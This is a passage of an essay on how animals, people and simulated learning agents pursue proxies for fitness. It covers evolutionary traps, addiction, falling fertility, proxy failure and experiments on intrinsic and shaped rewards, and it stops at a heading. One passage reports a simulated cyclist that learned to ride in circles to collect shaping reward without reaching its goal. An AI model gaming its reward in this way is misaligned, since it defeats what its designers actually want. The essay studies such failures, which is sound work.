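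Studies of primates provide evidence for such a stage. Spurrett cites a study in which neurons that control monkeys' eye movements responded to the value of both drinks and social rewards. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) reviews brain scans of people who were offered food, money and other goods. Activity in two regions, one of them in the striatum, increased with the value of each kind of good and helped predict how people would trade one for another.

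Sripada defends the common-currency view for a wide range of human decisions, against critics including Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv. The critics point out that some reinforcement learning methods adjust an agent's tendencies to act without estimating what each action is worth. An agent that learned rock-paper-scissors this way could end up playing each move a third of the time, but those fractions wouldn't measure what the moves are worth. Sripada replies that the agent still needed a single measure of reward to learn, so it used a common currency during learning, though not when choosing.

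This reply works for learning, but it concedes that an animal trained in this way would not compare its needs on any scale at the moment of choice, which is when Cabanac thinks pleasure guides the decision. Natural selection would have adjusted any tendency that the animal inherited, and in that case the only common measure might be fitness itself. Sripada also differs from Cabanac in that he defines value by its effect on decisions and leaves open how value relates to felt pleasure.

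### Hunger and fear in simulated fish

A fairly crude mechanism can settle conflicts well enough for an animal to survive. In *Effects of the Emotion System on Adaptive Behavior* (2013), Jarl Giske, Sigrunn Eliassen and colleagues simulated a population of fish that had to find food and avoid predators. Each fish inherited genes that determined how strongly its hunger and fear responded to what it sensed. The stronger of the two determined the fish's overall state and narrowed its attention, so a frightened fish attended mainly to danger.

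Over many generations of selection, the fish population evolved shared ways of responding to its surroundings with hunger or fear, without any fish calculating its fitness. At times, what a fish paid attention to affected its growth and survival more than where it swam.

Giske and his colleagues built hunger, fear and the contest between them into their simulated fish, so the simulation shows that this design can produce adaptive behaviour but not that real fish work this way. The contest requires the strengths of hunger and fear to be compared on a common scale, but the comparison only determines which motive takes over and doesn't add up the advantages and disadvantages of each action.

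In *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* (2019), Sergey Budaev, Giske and colleagues criticise models that work out what an animal should do but leave out how it does it. Their simulation framework adds the ability to predict the future and pursue goals, and they treat the animal's bodily and mental condition as one overall state.

### A harder test for a single scale

A researcher could test whether an animal weighs its needs on a single scale by measuring how it trades three of them against each other. Suppose that a blackbird in a given bodily condition will accept at most a 1% risk of death for a gram of fat, and will give up at most a gram of fat for a warm night. If it uses a single scale, it should also accept at most a 1% risk of death for a warm night in that condition. If it has a separate mechanism for each pair of needs, the risk it accepts for a warm night could be quite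 different.

A mismatch would be evidence against a single consistent scale, but a match would be weaker evidence for one, because selection could have adjusted three separate mechanisms until they agreed. The minnows and Cabanac's volunteers traded one need against another, but either a single scale or a mechanism that handles only that pair of needs could produce such a trade-off.

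## What happens when a proxy stops tracking fitness?

Weighing hunger against fear serves an animal well only while food nourishes it and the things it fears are dangerous. A proxy can stop tracking fitness even while the animal's senses and motives work as before. Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when the environment changes so that a cue that once led to good choices now leads to bad ones.

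### Mayflies that lay their eggs on roads

An adult mayfly lives only briefly, and a female has to find water to lay her eggs in. Light reflected from a smooth, dark water surface is horizontally polarised, meaning that it vibrates mostly in the horizontal direction. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, watched six species near a mountain creek outside Budapest. The insects mated above a dry road beside the creek, and females laid their eggs on it. One female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and any laid on asphalt die.

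To find out what attracted the insects, Kriska and his colleagues spread test sheets on the road and counted landings on a patch ten centimetres square, for 30 seconds at a time. In 14 counts one evening, 530 mayflies landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. In five counts of another species the next year, 241 landed on shiny black plastic and one on matt black cloth. Neither shine nor darkness alone, then, attracted them. Unlike the other surfaces, the shiny black plastic reflected strongly and horizontally polarised light, as smooth, dark asphalt does.

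The females touched the road several times before laying, so feeling a dry surface evidently didn't stop them. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* mentions an earlier record of 1.5 million mayflies on one illuminated road surface in a single night. Dragonflies make the same mistake. According to *Polarized vision in the eyes of the most effective predators*, observers have seen them lay eggs on the bonnet of a parked car.

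### Preferences with no upper limit

A false cue can also attract an animal more than the real thing does. Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. An oystercatcher will try to sit on an artificial egg several times the size of its own.

Selection could leave a preference without an upper limit. Suppose a bird's eggs weigh between 40 and 50 grams and the heavier ones hatch more often. A rule to sit on the heaviest egg works over that whole range. A rule that also rejected eggs above 100 grams would do no better, because no such eggs exist, so selection couldn't favour it. The preference beyond 50 grams is an accident of how the bird's brain extends the rule.

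Other animals can exploit this kind of preference. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) discusses birds and fish whose females prefer redder males. Biologists often take the colour as a sign of quality because it depends on carotenoids, pigments linked to a male's metabolism. But some male fish make a different red pigment that may take fewer resources to make, and some male birds have feather structures that make the same amount of pigment look more colourful. Females can't always tell whether a male is redder because he has more carotenoids.

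### Drugs and sweeteners

An addictive drug interferes with the signals an animal uses to learn what is worth doing. John and colleagues treat the chemical dopamine as one of the brain's proxies for value. An unexpected reward normally triggers a burst of dopamine, which strengthens the neural connections behind whatever led to the reward. Many addictive drugs act directly on this system.

The blackbird's learning rule, which corrects its estimate by half the error each time, can illustrate the effect. If a patch always yields three worms, the corrections shrink as the estimate approaches 3, and learning stops. Now suppose a drug with no food value keeps the error from ever registering as less than 1. Each dose then adds half a unit to the estimate, however high it already is. After seven doses the bird values the drug at 3.5, more than the worms, and that value keeps rising with further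 doses. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed a model of this kind in 2004. Real cravings don't grow forever, and the model leaves out tolerance. According to John and colleagues, repeated use makes the dopamine system less sensitive, so the user needs larger doses and everything else loses some of its appeal. They also cite evidence that dopamine has more to do with wanting than with enjoyment, which would explain how someone can crave a drug without liking it much.

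If an addict chooses the drug again and again, though, an economist could say that the addict simply prefers it. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, argues that addiction uses the same reward process as any other choice and differs from it only in its time course, because the addict's preference is temporary. One explanation is that people and animals discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently. In a simple version,

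present value = reward ÷ (1 + delay in days)

Suppose a drinker values an evening's drinking at 10 and a clear head the next day at 15, and discounts each by dividing it by one plus the delay in days. Five days before the evening, the drinking is worth 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, and the clear head 15 ÷ 7, or about 2.1, so the drinker plans to stay sober. On the evening itself, the drinking is worth 10 and the clear head 7.5, so the drinker drinks.

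People who use artificial sweeteners usually have no such regrets. Aspartame fits the taste receptor for sugar and, by John and colleagues' figure, tastes about 200 times as sweet. Twenty milligrams can therefore replace a four-gram spoonful of sugar, cutting about 16 calories to less than a tenth of a calorie. The receptor's response no longer tracks food value, which is why the person chose the sweetener. John and colleagues call it proxy appropriation when a person uses the failure of one proxy to serve another goal, such as losing weight.

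Contraception resembles the sweetener more than the drug, because most people who use it would make the same choice a month earlier or later. But it can reduce their fitness far more than a diet drink could. Ainslie cites birth control as a case where welfare and number of offspring move in opposite directions.

### Why did richer people have fewer children?

*Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* reports that fertility in most European countries began to fall in the later nineteenth century, typically from more than five children per mother to fewer than three by about 1970. This is puzzling because living standards were rising, and biologists expect animals with more resources to have more young. The pattern within populations is also puzzling. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* explains that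 wealthier people in traditional societies have often had more children, whereas many studies of people in market economies find that the wealthier have fewer children than the poor, or no more.

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists "adaptive lag" among the rival explanations for the decline. On this account, selection gave people a desire for sex and didn't need to give them a preference about family size, but modern contraception then separated sex from reproduction. Contraception clearly matters, but modern methods can't have started the decline, which began decades before the pill. Restricting birth control doesn't reverse the decline for long either. Births jumped when Romania suddenly banned abortion in 1967, but *Downside of Fertility* notes that the increase did not last. People seem to have wanted small families and used whatever means they had to limit births.

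Small families might still be good for fitness if parents with few children can give each one more education and money, and those children leave more descendants in the long run. The advantage would have to be large. For a couple with two children to catch up with a couple with four within three further generations, each of their descendants would need to have about 26% more children than those of the larger family, since 1.26³ is about 2.

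Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested whether anything like this happens. They used records of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, together with information on their parents and all their registered descendants up to 2009. Because the youngest generations were still growing, the researchers estimated each person's fitness as

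fitness = sum over living descendants of (relatedness × expected number of further children)

Relatedness is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/8 for a great-grandchild. For example, a woman might have one daughter who is past childbearing, two grandchildren who can each expect 0.8 more children, and three great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.8. Her estimated fitness would be 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 1.6 + 1/8 × 5.4, or about 1.08.

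Small families did help descendants get ahead. After adjusting for the parents' social position, cohort members from families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes, and the benefit was greatest in families already well off. The benefit faded over the generations, with the size of the original family accounting for 2.0% of the variation in education among the children, 1.1% among the grandchildren and 0.3% among the great-grandchildren.

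But beyond the first generation, the descendants of small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or marry by 40 than those of larger families, and they had no more children. Among the cohort members, estimated fitness rose almost in a straight line with the number of children and showed no sign of levelling off in the largest families. The correlation was 0.84, though some of that is automatic because a person with more children has more descendants to count. The straight line is better evidence, because fitness would have peaked at a moderate family size if that size were best. The cohort members averaged 1.7 children, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness.

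The study covers one part of one rich country, and family sizes were not randomly assigned. It also couldn't detect a benefit of wealth that appears only during a war or a severe famine. Still, it is the most direct test of the idea that having fewer children leads to more descendants in later generations, and the result is clearly negative. Having fewer children may have improved fitness in harsher conditions. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports a trade-off between the number and quality of offspring among Finns of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before health care and living standards improved.

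### Have people abandoned what selection favoured?

One reading of these findings is that humans learned how reproduction works, chose other goals, and now act against the purpose for which their desires evolved. The other is that they still want much the same things as before, such as sex, status, and children and kin to look after. These things were always the proxies, and pursuing them no longer produces many descendants.

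Goodman and colleagues describe an explanation by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan that supports the second reading. He argues that people evolved to seek wealth and status and to balance family size against them, because both used to predict how well their children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's education, but nearly all children survive anyway and few adults are too poor to have children. The same motives therefore lead to small families. This fits the Swedish results, since parents who had few children got what Kaplan says they sought.

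It is less obvious why people who love children stop at two. A likely answer follows from Samuelson and Swinkels' point that an animal that likes sex needs no separate liking for courtship. If sex reliably led to pregnancy and parents cared for the babies they had, a strong desire for many children would have added little to fitness. Selection could therefore have left that desire weak, and the number of children people have now depends on it rather than on the desire for sex.

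Culture may also give people new motives, rather than just placing old ones in new surroundings. Schulz (2014) notes in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* that in a species like ours, a preference for what is popular or entertaining can spread even if it harms fitness. Some modern wishes, such as the wish for a career that leaves no time for children, may be partly new in this way. Even so, this doesn't mean that people once aimed at fitness and then gave it up. A farmer in 1700 with eight children need not have wanted descendants any more than people do today. He had fewer ways to get the other things he wanted without having children.

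### A general account of proxy failure

John and colleagues think failures like these have something in common with failures of government targets and school tests. They open with a 1902 campaign against rats in Hanoi, in which the French colonial authorities offered one cent for each rat's tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents farmed rats for the bounty.

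In their terms, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents by a proxy for it. The authorities who paid residents for rat tails, for example, were a regulator whose goal was fewer rats. In addiction, the regulator is the brain system that prioritises behaviours, and the agents are the neural representations of possible actions, which compete for influence. John and colleagues argue that a proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal if rewards or selection depend on the proxy and there are ways to produce it that don't equally serve the goal. Agents then tend to find the easiest way to produce it, even if nobody intends to cheat. Some marsupials, for instance, bear more young than they have teats, and one observer saw 18 newborn opossums reach a pouch and compete for 13. The race favours vigorous young, but also young that grow strong forelimbs at the expense of the rest of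 the body.

The account fits some of the cases above better than others. Asphalt is a new part of the mayflies' environment that attracts them by accident, and roads don't become more like water when more mayflies land on them. Sellers of drugs and fast food, however, earn more from whatever people find hardest to resist, so they have a reason to keep searching for it, and this second kind of failure is likely to get worse over time.

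John and colleagues suggest that failure becomes more likely as a system gets more complex, but they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this. They also stress that pressure towards failure need not lead to failure, because selection may act against regulators that use bad proxies. A female bird that often chooses poor mates leaves fewer young, so selection favours females with better judgement. Males may then evolve new ways to deceive them, and John and colleagues call this arms race a proxy treadmill. In a commentary published with the article, Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers add that some people exploit a request they understand, like a child who is told to put the tablet down and goes on watching it on the table. Such deliberate misunderstanding differs from the mistake a mayfly makes when it lays eggs on a road.

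Kurth-Nelson and colleagues reply that a diverse set of proxies limits the damage. Each of a person's goals is a poor stand-in for fitness by itself, but together they do better, and the worst failures occur when one goal takes over, as in addiction. The statistics of averages support this up to a point. Say that n proxies each misjudge fitness with an error of variance 1, and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is

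(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

With four proxies, this is 0.25 if the errors are independent but 0.63 if their correlation is 0.5. Diversity therefore helps much less if one change in the environment misleads several proxies at once. Falling fertility looks like an example. People with two children can satisfy and balance their desires for sex, comfort, status and family life, which protects their health but not their fitness.

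### How quickly can a proxy recover?

Learning can correct a proxy within days if the bad result arrives soon and the animal can sense it, as when a sweet drink makes a rat ill. A mayfly can't learn from what happens to her eggs, because she dies soon after laying them. Addiction is hard to unlearn because the drug distorts the signal that the brain learns from.

Selection takes generations to correct a proxy. Ainslie gives the example of a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations. A rough calculation shows how much the pace depends on the harm. Suppose that one individual in 1,000 inherits a better response, and that this multiplies its number of surviving offspring by 1 + a. If the advantage stays constant, the better type makes up half the population after about ln(999) ÷ ln(1 + a) generations:

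| Advantage (a) | Generations | Years, at 30 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 300 |
| 10% | 72 | 2,200 |
| 1% | 694 | 21,000 |

A mayfly population that lost half its eggs to a road could recover in about ten generations if some females already avoided asphalt and enough of the population survived. People who inherited a stronger desire for children might take a couple of thousand years to become the majority, and few human environments stay the same for that long. Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data, so their study doesn't show whether any such change has begun.

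Removing the false cue can be much faster. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* describes a matt surface copied from rose petals, which polarises light only weakly. In field tests it attracted almost no mayflies, while smooth black plastic attracted many.

### What a failure proves

A mayfly that wanted only descendants would also lay its eggs on asphalt if it mistook the asphalt for water, so the mayflies' mistake does not by itself show what motivates them. Contraception is better evidence, because people use it to avoid having children. If their motive were fitness itself, knowing that contraception prevents children would make them stop using it.

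Neither case shows that the proxy was badly designed for the conditions in which it evolved. It wasn't perfect even then, since Kriska and colleagues note that natural tar pits also lured insects looking for water. But suppose that tar made up one in 10,000 of the surfaces that looked like water to a mayfly, and that she would have lost 1% of her eggs on average by checking each surface properly, because birds would have had longer to catch her in the air. She would have lost only 0.01% on average by trusting the light, a hundredth as many. Checking becomes worthwhile only once roads and plastic sheets make up more than one in a hundred of the surfaces she might choose.

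## Do artificial agents achieve more with a proxy than with the true objective?

In several experiments with simulated animals, agents rewarded only for the true objective did much worse than agents rewarded for a proxy, even though the programmer judged both by the true objective. The agents were otherwise identical and lived in the same worlds. Biologists can't make this comparison with real animals, because they can't raise two mayflies that differ only in what motivates them.

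### Judging a reward function by its results

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separated the reward an agent learns from and the score by which its designer judges it. They call the score fitness. In their framework, the best reward function for an agent is the one that leads it to the highest fitness on average:

r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)]

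The letter h is the complete history of one life, in which an agent A learns from the reward function r in some environment. F turns that history into a number, such as how many worms the agent ate. E is the average over many lives, which differ because the environment varies (a distribution P gives the chance of each) and because luck affects every life. R is the set of reward functions the agent could use, and "arg max" picks the one with the highest average value of F.

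The formula describes one search inside another. During its life, the agent searches for behaviour that earns more reward, guided only by r. After many lives, the designer compares the reward functions by F and keeps the best. The designer's search can only build in what the environments have in common, such as the fact that food is worth eating, but the agent can learn whatever is particular to its own environment, such as where the food is.

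The set of reward functions R includes the fitness-based one, which rewards exactly what F measures, so the best reward function in R is by definition at least as good. Whether it is better depends on the agent, whose senses, memory and learning rule stay the same whichever reward function it is given.

### A bird that can't see its food

Singh and colleagues tested this with a simulated bird on a grid of 3 by 3 squares. Each row was a corridor with a dead end on the right. A worm lay at one of the three dead ends, and when the bird ate it, a new one appeared at one of the other two. The bird could move in four directions or eat. It sensed only its own position, whether it was hungry and whether there was a worm on its square. Fitness was the number of worms the bird ate in 10,000 steps, as a stand-in for offspring, so a reward for eating is the true objective here.

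The bird learned by counting. If it had taken an action in a given situation ten times and found a worm three times, it put the chance of a worm at 30%. At every step it worked out the best plan from these estimates and followed it. It had no memory of which corridors it had just checked.

The researchers considered reward functions with two ingredients, one for having just eaten and one for doing something the bird hadn't done recently. If c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, the best reward function they found was

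reward = 0.147 × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

An action that the bird repeats on the very next step earns nothing from the second term. One that it last took ten steps ago earns 0.89, about six times as much as a worm. These are the average results over 200 sampled environments:

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
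|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that got rewards only for eating ate about one worm in its life. Singh and colleagues attribute this to its model, which "hallucinates" food in places where the bird has found it before. Under the rules of the simulation, that could trap the bird. At first it knows of no action that leads to food, so it picks actions at random. Eventually it wanders to the end of, say, the top corridor and eats a worm there. All it has learned about food is that entering the end of that corridor leads to a worm, so it steps back and enters again. There is no worm this time, and its estimate of the chance of finding one falls from certainty to one in two, then to one in three and one in four as it keeps trying. The estimate never reaches zero, and the bird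 knows of no other way to get food, so it doesn't stop. Meanwhile the new worm is in another corridor and will stay there until the bird eats it.

The bird with the best reward function has the same faulty model. But it soon stops getting rewarded for going in and out of one corridor, so it checks the corridors systematically and finds worms. It also needs the small reward for eating, because otherwise it would usually leave the worms uneaten.

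The difference between 1.09 and 408.7 overstates the value of the proxy, because the fitness-based bird always followed its plan, and almost any learner that sometimes acted at random would have escaped the trap. The best reward function led to nearly seven times as many worms as acting at random, which is a better baseline. The researchers also chose the ingredient for recent actions because they expected exploration to help, so their search only found how much weight to give it.

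### Boxes that stay empty for half a lifetime

Another of their experiments was a fairer test of the fitness-based reward. The agents sometimes acted at random, and the researchers tried each reward function with several rates of random action and learning, then used its best result.

Each agent moved around a 6 by 6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box held food. When the agent opened it, the food escaped after a single step, so the agent had to eat at once. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness was the number of meals. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the boxes, but not on the agent's location.

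In one version of the experiment, an agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The best fitness-based reward function gave 0.5 when the agent had just eaten and −0.01 at all other times. An agent with this function got −0.01 at every step of the first half of its life, whether it opened a box or bumped into a wall, so it had no reason to keep opening boxes.

The best reward function overall gave the agent 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry beside a half-open box and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. Opening a box therefore raised a hungry agent's reward by 0.04, even when the box was empty. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, so they had already learned how to reach and open the boxes by the time food appeared.

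They also ate more efficiently. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer, so the best policy in most environments is to go back and forth between the boxes. Agents with the fitness-based reward tended to wait by one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open for even longer, but they spent so much time opening boxes that they ate less.

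The small negative number in the fitness-based reward also mattered. An agent starts with values close to zero for every action. If each hungry step gives a reward of −0.01 and the agent discounts the future by 1% a step, the value of anything it has tried without finding food falls towards −0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = −1. Untried actions then have higher values, so the agent keeps exploring. Agents that got 0 for hungry steps lacked this incentive to explore and did far worse. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so these agents had the same objective and differed only in how they learned.

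### A thirst that nobody scored

A year earlier, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) described a simpler experiment, closer to an animal's needs. Food was always available in one corner of the grid and water in another. A thirsty agent could not eat. After it drank, its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness was the number of steps in a 75,000-step life on which the agent was not hungry, with no credit for drinking.

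Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04 a step, and fitness fell steeply when the penalty was larger or smaller. With much larger penalties, agents avoided thirst more successfully but ate less. The search had in effect given the agents a motive to drink, at a particular strength, although water did not count toward the score.

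An agent with a fitness-based reward could in principle have learned to drink, since it needed water in order to eat. But it would have had to connect a drink with a meal on the other side of the grid. The penalty for thirst gave the agent immediate feedback, as hunger does for an animal with young to raise.

Trying every combination works only when there are few of them. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used genetic programming on the same task. This method treats each reward function as a short computer program, keeps the programs whose agents do best and produces variants of them. The evolved functions did better than the best one Singh and colleagues had found, partly because the earlier search had considered only certain fixed values. Adding two or four irrelevant inputs that changed at random slowed the search relatively little. These results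 were preliminary, and Niekum had chosen the task because it was small.

### Why hints are not enough

A programmer might hope to speed up learning with extra rewards that leave the objective alone. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this, and researchers now call such additions shaping rewards. The programmer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′ it gets an extra

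γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. Suppose that a blackbird's lawn has a potential of 1, everywhere else has 0, and there is no discounting. The bird gets 1 for arriving on the lawn and loses 1 for leaving it, so it gains nothing by flying back and forth. Over a long life the extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to −Φ(start) whatever the bird does. They therefore can't change which behaviour is best.

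An agent that is rewarded for moving towards a goal, with no penalty for moving away, can learn to collect the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with this kind of reward, and it learned to ride in circles.

Shaping rewards are safer, but they could not have freed the bird from its corridor, because a reward has to change which plan is best to do that. Ng and his colleagues proved that shaping rewards leave the best plan unchanged in any world, including the imaginary world of the bird's model. The bird already finds the best plan in that world, which is to go back to where it last ate. If shaping rewards were added to the reward for eating, that plan would still be best and the bird would still be stuck.

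Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping rewards have the same effect as giving the agent different initial values. Experience gradually overwrites those values, so the agent can unlearn the shaping, as Niekum notes. An agent that started with a high value for opening boxes would probably have lost it during 10,000 steps without food, just before opening them became useful.

Shaping can still help an agent that would learn a good policy without it, but slowly. Singh and colleagues mention work by Stefan Elfwing and others, who used a genetic algorithm to find shaping rewards that improved a learner's performance.

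### What a better agent would need

A bird with a memory would not need rewards for novelty. It would know that the next worm can't be where it has just eaten and that it needn't recheck a corridor it has found empty. If the corridors join only at their left-hand ends, it takes five moves to travel between adjacent dead ends and six between the top and bottom ones. A bird that planned its route well would then eat a worm every 8.7 steps on average, or about 1,150 in its life. Even with the best reward function, the forgetful bird ate only roughly a third as many worms as this better agent could have eaten with a reward for eating alone.

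Rewarding the better bird mostly for novelty would not help it and would probably harm it, because it would be skilled enough to find novelty at the expense of worms. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels' result that a creature that fully understood its world would do best if it wanted only descendants. Singh and colleagues cite that result and say that a simple fitness-based reward would eventually lead to the best policy if the agent had enough time, an unchanging environment, an adequate view of its situation and a suitable learning rule. Even then, the agent's fitness would depend on its whole life, including the time it spent learning.

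Improving the agent is thus an alternative to improving its reward. Which takes less effort will vary, but searching for a reward can require a lot of computation. In the boxes experiment, testing 54,000 reward functions in 200 environments each meant simulating 10.8 million lives. The agent with the best reward function benefits from all of them, while the agent with the fitness-based reward learns only from its own life. The comparison is fair as a test of whether an individual does better with a well-chosen proxy, since animals also inherit motives that were tested over their ancestors' lives. It is less useful to engineers deciding which approach to take, because it leaves out most of the computation used to find the reward.

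Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook gives the standard advice that a reward should specify what a robot should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues think this still holds for anyone who designs a reward by intuition. Their own reward functions broke the rule successfully because each had led to a higher real score than thousands of others.

### Curiosity in animals

The bird's reward for doing something new resembles curiosity. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles for hours without any other reward. In other experiments, rats crossed electrified grids to reach an unfamiliar space, and hungry rats sometimes explored one instead of eating.

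The urge to explore seems to be inherited, like hunger. Singh and colleagues give two reasons why most psychologists rejected the theory that animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have had much experience of its benefits. The urge to explore also doesn't fade when exploring stops leading to food, as a liking learned by association would.

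The foraging experiment suggests why selection might favour such an urge in an animal that can't see its food or remember where it has looked. It doesn't show that curiosity evolved for this reason, but it fits the researchers' wider argument that hunger and curiosity differ only in degree. Eating and play are both means to reproduction, and eating contributes to it more directly.

### Populations that evolve their own rewards

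In all these experiments a researcher wrote down a fitness score and a program picked the winners. Natural selection works without either.

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman combined evolution with learning in a population of simulated agents. Each agent inherited the starting weights of two neural networks. One network chose the agent's actions and changed as the agent learned. The other evaluated the agent's situation to guide that learning, and stayed fixed for life. Singh and colleagues point out that this inherited evaluation was closer to a value function than to a reward function, so the agents were born with estimates of how promising different situations were.

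Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let selection work on the reward function itself. Their agents moved around a flat world, touched food to eat it and spent energy on moving and on staying alive. An agent with more energy was less likely to die and more likely to produce a child. Each child started with a random policy, so it had to learn to forage from scratch, but it inherited two numbers from its parent with small random changes:

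reward = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (strength of movement)

The first agents had weights close to zero, so they had no strong likes or dislikes. The researchers ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each. Nearly all the agents alive towards the end had a positive weight for food, and most had a weight above 4.

The weight for movement was less predictable. Kanagawa and Doya expected agents to evolve a mild dislike of moving, something like fatigue, because it uses energy. This happened in three runs, but in the other two the agents evolved a strong liking for it. The researchers guess that this liking helps young agents, which have never eaten and would otherwise have no reason to go anywhere, but wastes energy in adults that already know how to forage. If so, the best reward would change with age, but the agents could not inherit a reward that did.

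Selection shaped these rewards only when agents had difficulty getting enough food. In a smaller world with the same food supply, agents ate about four and a half times as often, and their liking for food stayed weak. When the food kept moving between corners, so that learning mattered more, agents evolved a dislike of movement in most cases across all five runs.

Some of the evolved rewards were wrong. When the researchers added a poisonous food that cost energy, agents in most runs evolved a liking for it. Perhaps this did little harm, because they liked normal food more and there was three times as much of it. When the added food was merely less nutritious, the evolved reward weights for it ranged from negative to positive. Selection seems to have determined the reward that mattered most, while the others drifted.

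Kanagawa and Doya had to set their agents' energy use fairly carefully, because all ten test populations died out when movement used twice as much energy. Their study shows that selection can find a useful proxy without anyone defining fitness. It doesn't test whether that proxy works better than the true objective, because none of the agents were rewarded for survival or offspring.

### Rewarding fitness directly

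Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, thought it unnecessary to evolve rewards at all. In a simulation the programmer knows how many relatives each agent has, so it is possible to reward the agent for that. At every step of its life, an agent received

reward = sum over all living agents of (the share of its genes that they carry)

The sum includes the agent itself, so an agent with two living clones and a relative that shared half its genes would get 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. When an agent died, it got a final reward for all the copies of its genes that would exist afterwards, with later steps counting for less. If the family stayed at three clones for ever and each step counted for 90% as much as the one before, the final reward would be 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30. To avoid simulating the future, the researchers estimated this reward from the values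 that the surviving relatives had learned.

Five families of agents lived on a 50-by-50 grid, where they collected food, attacked their neighbours and reproduced if they had stored enough food. During training, they first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. They then began to reproduce, and violence within families was common until they learned to spare their kin. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began letting younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their food on to the next generation. When the researchers blocked attacks within one family at this stage, the family shrank, so the sacrifices had helped it.

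This is the best argument for rewarding fitness directly, because a programmer listing proxies would probably not have thought to include a willingness to be eaten by one's grandchildren. The agents also clearly did not get stuck like the bird in its corridor.

But they learned in unusually favourable conditions. They lived for at most 50 steps and got a reward at every step. They could sense how closely related their neighbours were and how large their family was, and they learned from 400 copies of the world running at the same time. A blackbird has none of these advantages. Abrantes and colleagues accept that such a reward is possible only in a simulation, where it is "given by God".

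The researchers also didn't systematically compare the fitness reward with a proxy. They compared it with a method that adjusts a neural network according to its overall results, without using the details of what happened during each life. Agents that learned from the fitness reward formed larger populations and drove the other method's agents to extinction. But the researchers note that the other method wasn't designed for worlds where several agents learn at once, and it was so slow with large networks that they had to use small ones.

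The paper's evidence about proxies is in an appendix. To speed up training, Abrantes and colleagues sometimes gave each agent a "sugary reward" for the food that it and its relatives collected. The same stages appeared with either reward, but families learned more slowly and less steadily with the fitness reward. When a family is bad at collecting food, its sugary reward falls immediately, but it loses members only later. So a proxy based on food made learning faster even in the clearest case of agents that learned from fitness.

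*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) proposed similar rewards and tested one in a much simpler setting. Pairs of agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus h times the other player's payoff, where h was the share of genes they had in common. Cooperating therefore changed an agent's reward by hb − c. If b is 2 and c is 1, cooperating raises the reward when the two players share more than half of their genes. The agents learned to cooperate in such cases, as Hamilton's rule in biology predicts for animals.

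The result is nearly guaranteed by the design, because the rule follows from the reward and the agents only had to learn which of two immediate rewards was larger. For richer worlds, Rosseau and colleagues propose three further rewards but have not yet tested them. The first rewards an agent for every related type of agent that still exists. The second rewards births of relatives and penalises their deaths. The third gives a reward for each living relative, much as Abrantes and colleagues did. Rosseau and colleagues recognise that in such worlds an agent's rewards would no longer follow from a single action. This would again make credit assignment hard, which is the problem proxies are supposed to solve.

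### Rewards that parents revise

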